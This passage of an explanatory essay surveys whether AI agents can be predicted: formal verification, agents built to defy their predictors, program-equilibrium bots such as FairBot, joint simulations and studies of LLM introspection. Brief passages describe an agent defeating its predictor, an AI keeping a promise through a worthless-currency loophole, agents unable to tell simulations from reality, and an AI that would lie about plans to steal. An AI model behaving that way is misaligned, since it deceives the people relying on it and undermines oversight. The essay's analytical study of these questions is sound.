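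The software around the network is ordinary code, though, so some of its properties can be proved. Qin and colleagues proved that their engine gives deterministic output, and a company could prove that its payment tool rejects every price above $70, whatever the model writes. Formal verification is therefore far better at showing that an agent cannot take an action than at showing that it won't take one available to it.

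### An agent that defies its predictor

An agent can work like Turing's self-defeating program. Suppose a supplier has a program that predicts whether any purchasing agent will accept a given offer, and a company builds a copy of it into its own agent. When an offer arrives, the agent runs the predictor on its own code and that offer, then does the opposite of what was predicted, so the prediction is always wrong.

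*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) constructs an agent that consults a given predictor and that the predictor gets wrong. It concludes that in general no algorithm can predict how an agent will behave. That is true if it means that no algorithm can predict every agent, but the predictor could still be right about all the agents that don't consult it.

The contrary agent can be deterministic and well understood. If the supplier's predictor answers "accept" whenever it fails to settle the question, the agent does the opposite and refuses. An onlooker who knows both programs can easily foresee the refusal, as long as the agent doesn't consult the onlooker.

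The agent therefore needs to learn the prediction before it acts, either from an announcement or by having the predictor's program and data. A supplier can prevent this by keeping the prediction secret, and can still prove afterwards that it made the prediction in advance. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* suggests using a sealed envelope, or a cryptographic commitment that the predictor opens once the agent has acted.

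The agent also needs enough computing time to finish the predictor's calculation. Suppose the agent must answer within ten minutes, and the supplier can run a copy for slightly longer than that. The copy starts running the predictor, which starts running another copy, and so on. When the ten minutes are up, the first copy still has no prediction, so it does whatever its code specifies for that case, such as refusing. The supplier sees this and correctly predicts that the agent will refuse.

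A predictor can succeed with only slightly more computing power than the agent it predicts. Aaronson cites a result from complexity theory that some program running for n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that runs for n² steps, where n is the length of the input. If the agent has more computing power than the supplier, it can work out the supplier's prediction and do something else. But a language model usually decides within seconds or minutes, so a supplier with a full copy could probably run it to the end.

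Predictions stated as probabilities are harder for an agent to defy. Suppose the supplier announces a probability p that the agent will accept, and the agent then accepts with probability 1 − p. An announcement of 50% is correct. More generally, at least one announcement is correct whenever the agent's probability of accepting changes continuously with p. But an agent that always accepts when p is below 50% and always refuses otherwise makes every announcement wrong.

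*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows how a predictor can handle an agent that does the opposite of what is predicted, by randomising its answers. The agent asks an idealised predictor, called an oracle, whether the agent's probability of outputting 1 is more than one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so any fixed answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the probability is exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

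In predictor-sensitive environments, a predictor often reveals its prediction by acting on it. When the driver in the desert offers a ride, he shows that he expects to be paid, and a contrary hitchhiker would respond by refusing to pay. But the driver only wants to know what the man would do after a ride, and he can correctly predict that the man would refuse. He therefore leaves the man in the desert for the night, and no prediction fails. A habit of defying predictions would help the man in Damascus, who survives if Death guesses wrong, but it harms anyone who needs to be trusted.

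### Is a smarter agent harder to predict?

Yampolskiy argues that people can't precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

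This proof equates predicting a decision with being able to come up with it. But someone with a copy of the system can predict its decision by running the copy, which supplies the intelligence, just as a person with a calculator can predict what another calculator will show. Even without a copy, a weak chess player can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture after losing a queen.

The argument is much stronger for a whole course of action. If an observer predicts each move of a grandmaster with 90% accuracy, and the errors are independent, the observer gets all of the next 40 moves right only about 1.5% of the time. But the observer can still be nearly sure that the grandmaster will beat a beginner. Yampolskiy's theorem allows statistical predictions that are better than chance, and he notes that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't foresee its moves but could predict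 that it would try to win.

He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, simple grids of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. For some automata, the only known way to learn their exact future is to run them. Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems by ignoring the small-scale detail.

The driver in the desert likewise needs to predict only whether the hitchhiker will pay, not what route it will take to the bank. But a smarter agent can still cause problems, because it may find options the predictor never imagined. An AI hitchhiker might technically keep its promise by paying in a currency that will soon be worthless. A driver who predicted only whether it would pay would have been right and still lost the reward. An agent's intelligence makes its choice harder to predict mainly when the choice depends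 on a plan the predictor couldn't have thought of.

### Programs that prove things about each other

In Tennenholtz's program games, programs read each other before acting, so any prediction takes place inside the game. CliqueBot avoids the difficulties above because it compares program texts instead of predicting behaviour. Such matching programs are fragile, but Tennenholtz proved that players can use them to support a very wide range of outcomes.

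A program called FairBot bases its choice on the other program's behaviour instead of its text. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. Each can cooperate only if it first proves that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. When Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science students and faculty members, around 95% guessed that both proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

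The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability. In outline, it starts from a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, both programs will cooperate". Suppose S has a proof. Then the programs can find it, check it, and combine the fact that S has a proof with what S states to prove that both will cooperate. Once they have proved that, they cooperate. So if S has a proof, both cooperate. That is what S states, so this reasoning is a proof of S, and both programs therefore cooperate. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem that tracks the lengths of these proofs, so that a limited search can find them.

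Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. It seems nicer than FairBot, but two of these programs defect against each other, through the same self-fulfilling logic that makes two FairBots cooperate.

FairBot can't cooperate with a program it can't analyse, however cooperative that program is. Critch and colleagues see this as a benefit, since it rewards programs for being legible. But it would exclude most agents built on language models, even an honest purchasing agent, because nobody knows how to prove what they will do.

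### Programs that run each other

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The chance of cooperating immediately prevents an endless regress of simulations, as it does in DiGiovanni and Clifton's simulating program.

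When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The chance that the chain continues beyond n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 1%, the chain contains 99 simulations on average and exceeds 1,000 in about one case in 23,000. The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies the one it simulated, so the outermost program cooperates too.

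The simulations need fresh random numbers. If every copy reused the seed that led the original to simulate, each would draw the same number and start another simulation, so the process would never stop.

The program also gives the other side a reason to cooperate. Take the payoffs from Frank's experiment, in which defecting always adds $1 and a partner's cooperation is worth $2. Against an ε-grounded FairBot, a program that cooperates with probability c gets

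1 + 2ε + c(1 − 2ε)

dollars on average. This rises with c as long as ε is below one half. With ε at 1%, a program that always defects averages $1.02 and one that always cooperates gets $2. The method needs only a copy that it can run, so it would work on a neural network too.

The method fails with three players because each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 1%, that average is 1.98, and after ten levels more than 900 simulations would be running on average. The process dies out by chance only about 1% of the time.

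Simulating only one of the other players, chosen at random, would stop the explosion, but it can leave a program without enough information to decide which player to punish. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player game in which the first player can take money from either of the others. If the first player simulates the second and the second defects, the simulation doesn't show whether that defection was unprovoked or was punishment for the third.

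One way to limit nested simulation is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the list begins 0.40, 0.73, 0.21, 0.004, and ε is 1%. Three numbers come before the first one below ε, so each program is at level 3. It simulates all the programs, but gives the simulated ones a list with at least the first number removed, so they are at level 2 or lower. A program at level 0 acts without simulating any others. With this list, the nesting can't go deeper than three levels, however many programs there are. The simulated programs can't detect that they are simulations, because their lists look like any others.

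Cooper and colleagues' programs can reach any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit it to. Without the shared list, no method based on simulation can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's matching programs can.

### Watching a simulation together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies agents that watch a simulation together. Two AI agents facing a prisoner's dilemma first see a simulation of themselves playing it, and then they play. In the program games above, by contrast, each program runs its own simulations, and in the earlier games one side gives up some of its payoff to simulate the other.

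Both agents still defect after watching a single simulation, because they then know that they are the real ones and that nobody will respond to what they do next.

It works if the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they act, and the agents inside that one do too. To keep the chain finite, the device rejects each request to simulate with, say, 1% probability. An agent that has just watched a series of simulations can't tell whether it is real or part of a simulation that another pair is watching. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

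Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen someone defect. Each agent in the chain has a 1% chance of being real. With Frank's payoffs, a real agent gains $1 by defecting. If a simulated agent defects, the real agents will see it and both defect, so its real counterpart loses $1. The gain comes 1% of the time and the loss 99% of the time, so the agent does better to cooperate.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly with no fixed end. It also has the drawbacks of repeated games. For instance, one agent can threaten to defect unless the other accepts an unfair deal, such as being cheated whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten.

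The result also requires simulations that look exactly like reality to the agents. If the agents can tell the two apart, the case of the single simulation applies again. Making a simulation convincing is easy for short programs, which see only their input, but much harder for agents with tools.

### Reading programs with a language model

All these programs follow fixed rules to analyse their opponents. A language model can instead read another program as a human programmer would. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model read each program's code and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates.

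The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Because some programs have revealing names, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also removed the comments and renamed the strategies, and the model was then right 88.0% of the time. When they replaced every name in the code with meaningless strings, accuracy fell only to 84.2%. Changing names therefore does little to hide a program's behaviour from a model, though this result doesn't extend to cryptographic obfuscation. Models did significantly worse on programs that make random choices.

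Several generations of models have since surpassed o4-mini, so these figures probably understate what a model can do today. They are also close to the 85.7% accuracy Alice needs, although the overall score doesn't show whether the model recognised cooperators and defectors equally well.

There is little reason to read the code to answer this question, though, because anyone can run a program for ten rounds and see what it does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got the correct answers this way. Reading is more useful when nobody knows which situation to test, as with the bug that took 64 megabytes of input to trigger.

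The programs in these games are also far more readable than a trained network. Todorov, t Napel and Müller bring the theory closer to current AI in *Parametric Open Source Games* by letting each player choose a list of numbers instead of a program. A player's action can depend on both players' numbers. In simple two-player games, they derive an exact threshold at which selfish learning shifts from defection to cooperation. However, the rule for turning the numbers into actions is known in advance, while a supplier with a language model's weights would have to work out what those weights imply about the model's promises.

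### Can models predict themselves and each other?

A predictor can ask a model to forecast an agent's behaviour instead of analysing the agent. The model might be the agent itself, a copy of it, or a different model that has seen examples of the agent's behaviour.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether models can use introspection to predict their own behaviour. They trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the first model's answers. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains, they counted a model as introspecting if it predicted itself better than an equally informed outsider could. Their models passed this test, and the researchers concluded that a model has access to information about itself that its behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

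Song and colleagues disputed this in 2025. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the experiment covered 21 models, and the apparent self-knowledge came from general similarity between models.

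On one view, a model predicts itself well because it is good at predicting similar models, and it is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position. It accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others and attributes this to the concepts a model has learned, but does not conclude that the model observes its own processing.

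In another experiment, from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature setting had been high or low. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that the first model did no better than the others. It seemed to rely on clues that anyone could see, and it usually reported a low temperature if the prompt had asked for a "factual" sentence.

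Some later evidence favours self-knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which models were trained to make choices using random weights for different attributes, much as a buyer might weigh price against delivery time. The models then reported how much weight they gave each attribute, without seeing their earlier choices. In two tests, these reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the choices, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. The training may simply have taught the models a fact about themselves, which they later recalled, but the reports would be equally useful for prediction either way. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also cites a finding that leading models predict their own behaviour better than peer models do.

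Suppliers can use these results without settling the dispute. If forecasts are accurate because the forecasting model resembles the agent, an outsider should ask the most similar model available. A supplier who knows which open-weight model a purchasing agent is based on could download that model and ask it what such an agent would do. If models do have private knowledge of themselves, the supplier would need to ask the agent itself or an exact copy. But someone with an exact copy can usually run it in the situation and see what it does, without asking for a forecast.

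A correlation of 0.54 is also fairly weak. If the true and reported weights both followed bell curves, a report would correctly show whether a weight was above or below average about 68% of the time. A forecast that accurate would be useful to the driver in Parfit's desert but not to Alice. The trained models also had no reason to lie about their weights. If Bobble's AI has instructions to steal Alice's savings, it may know that it will and still say no when she asks.
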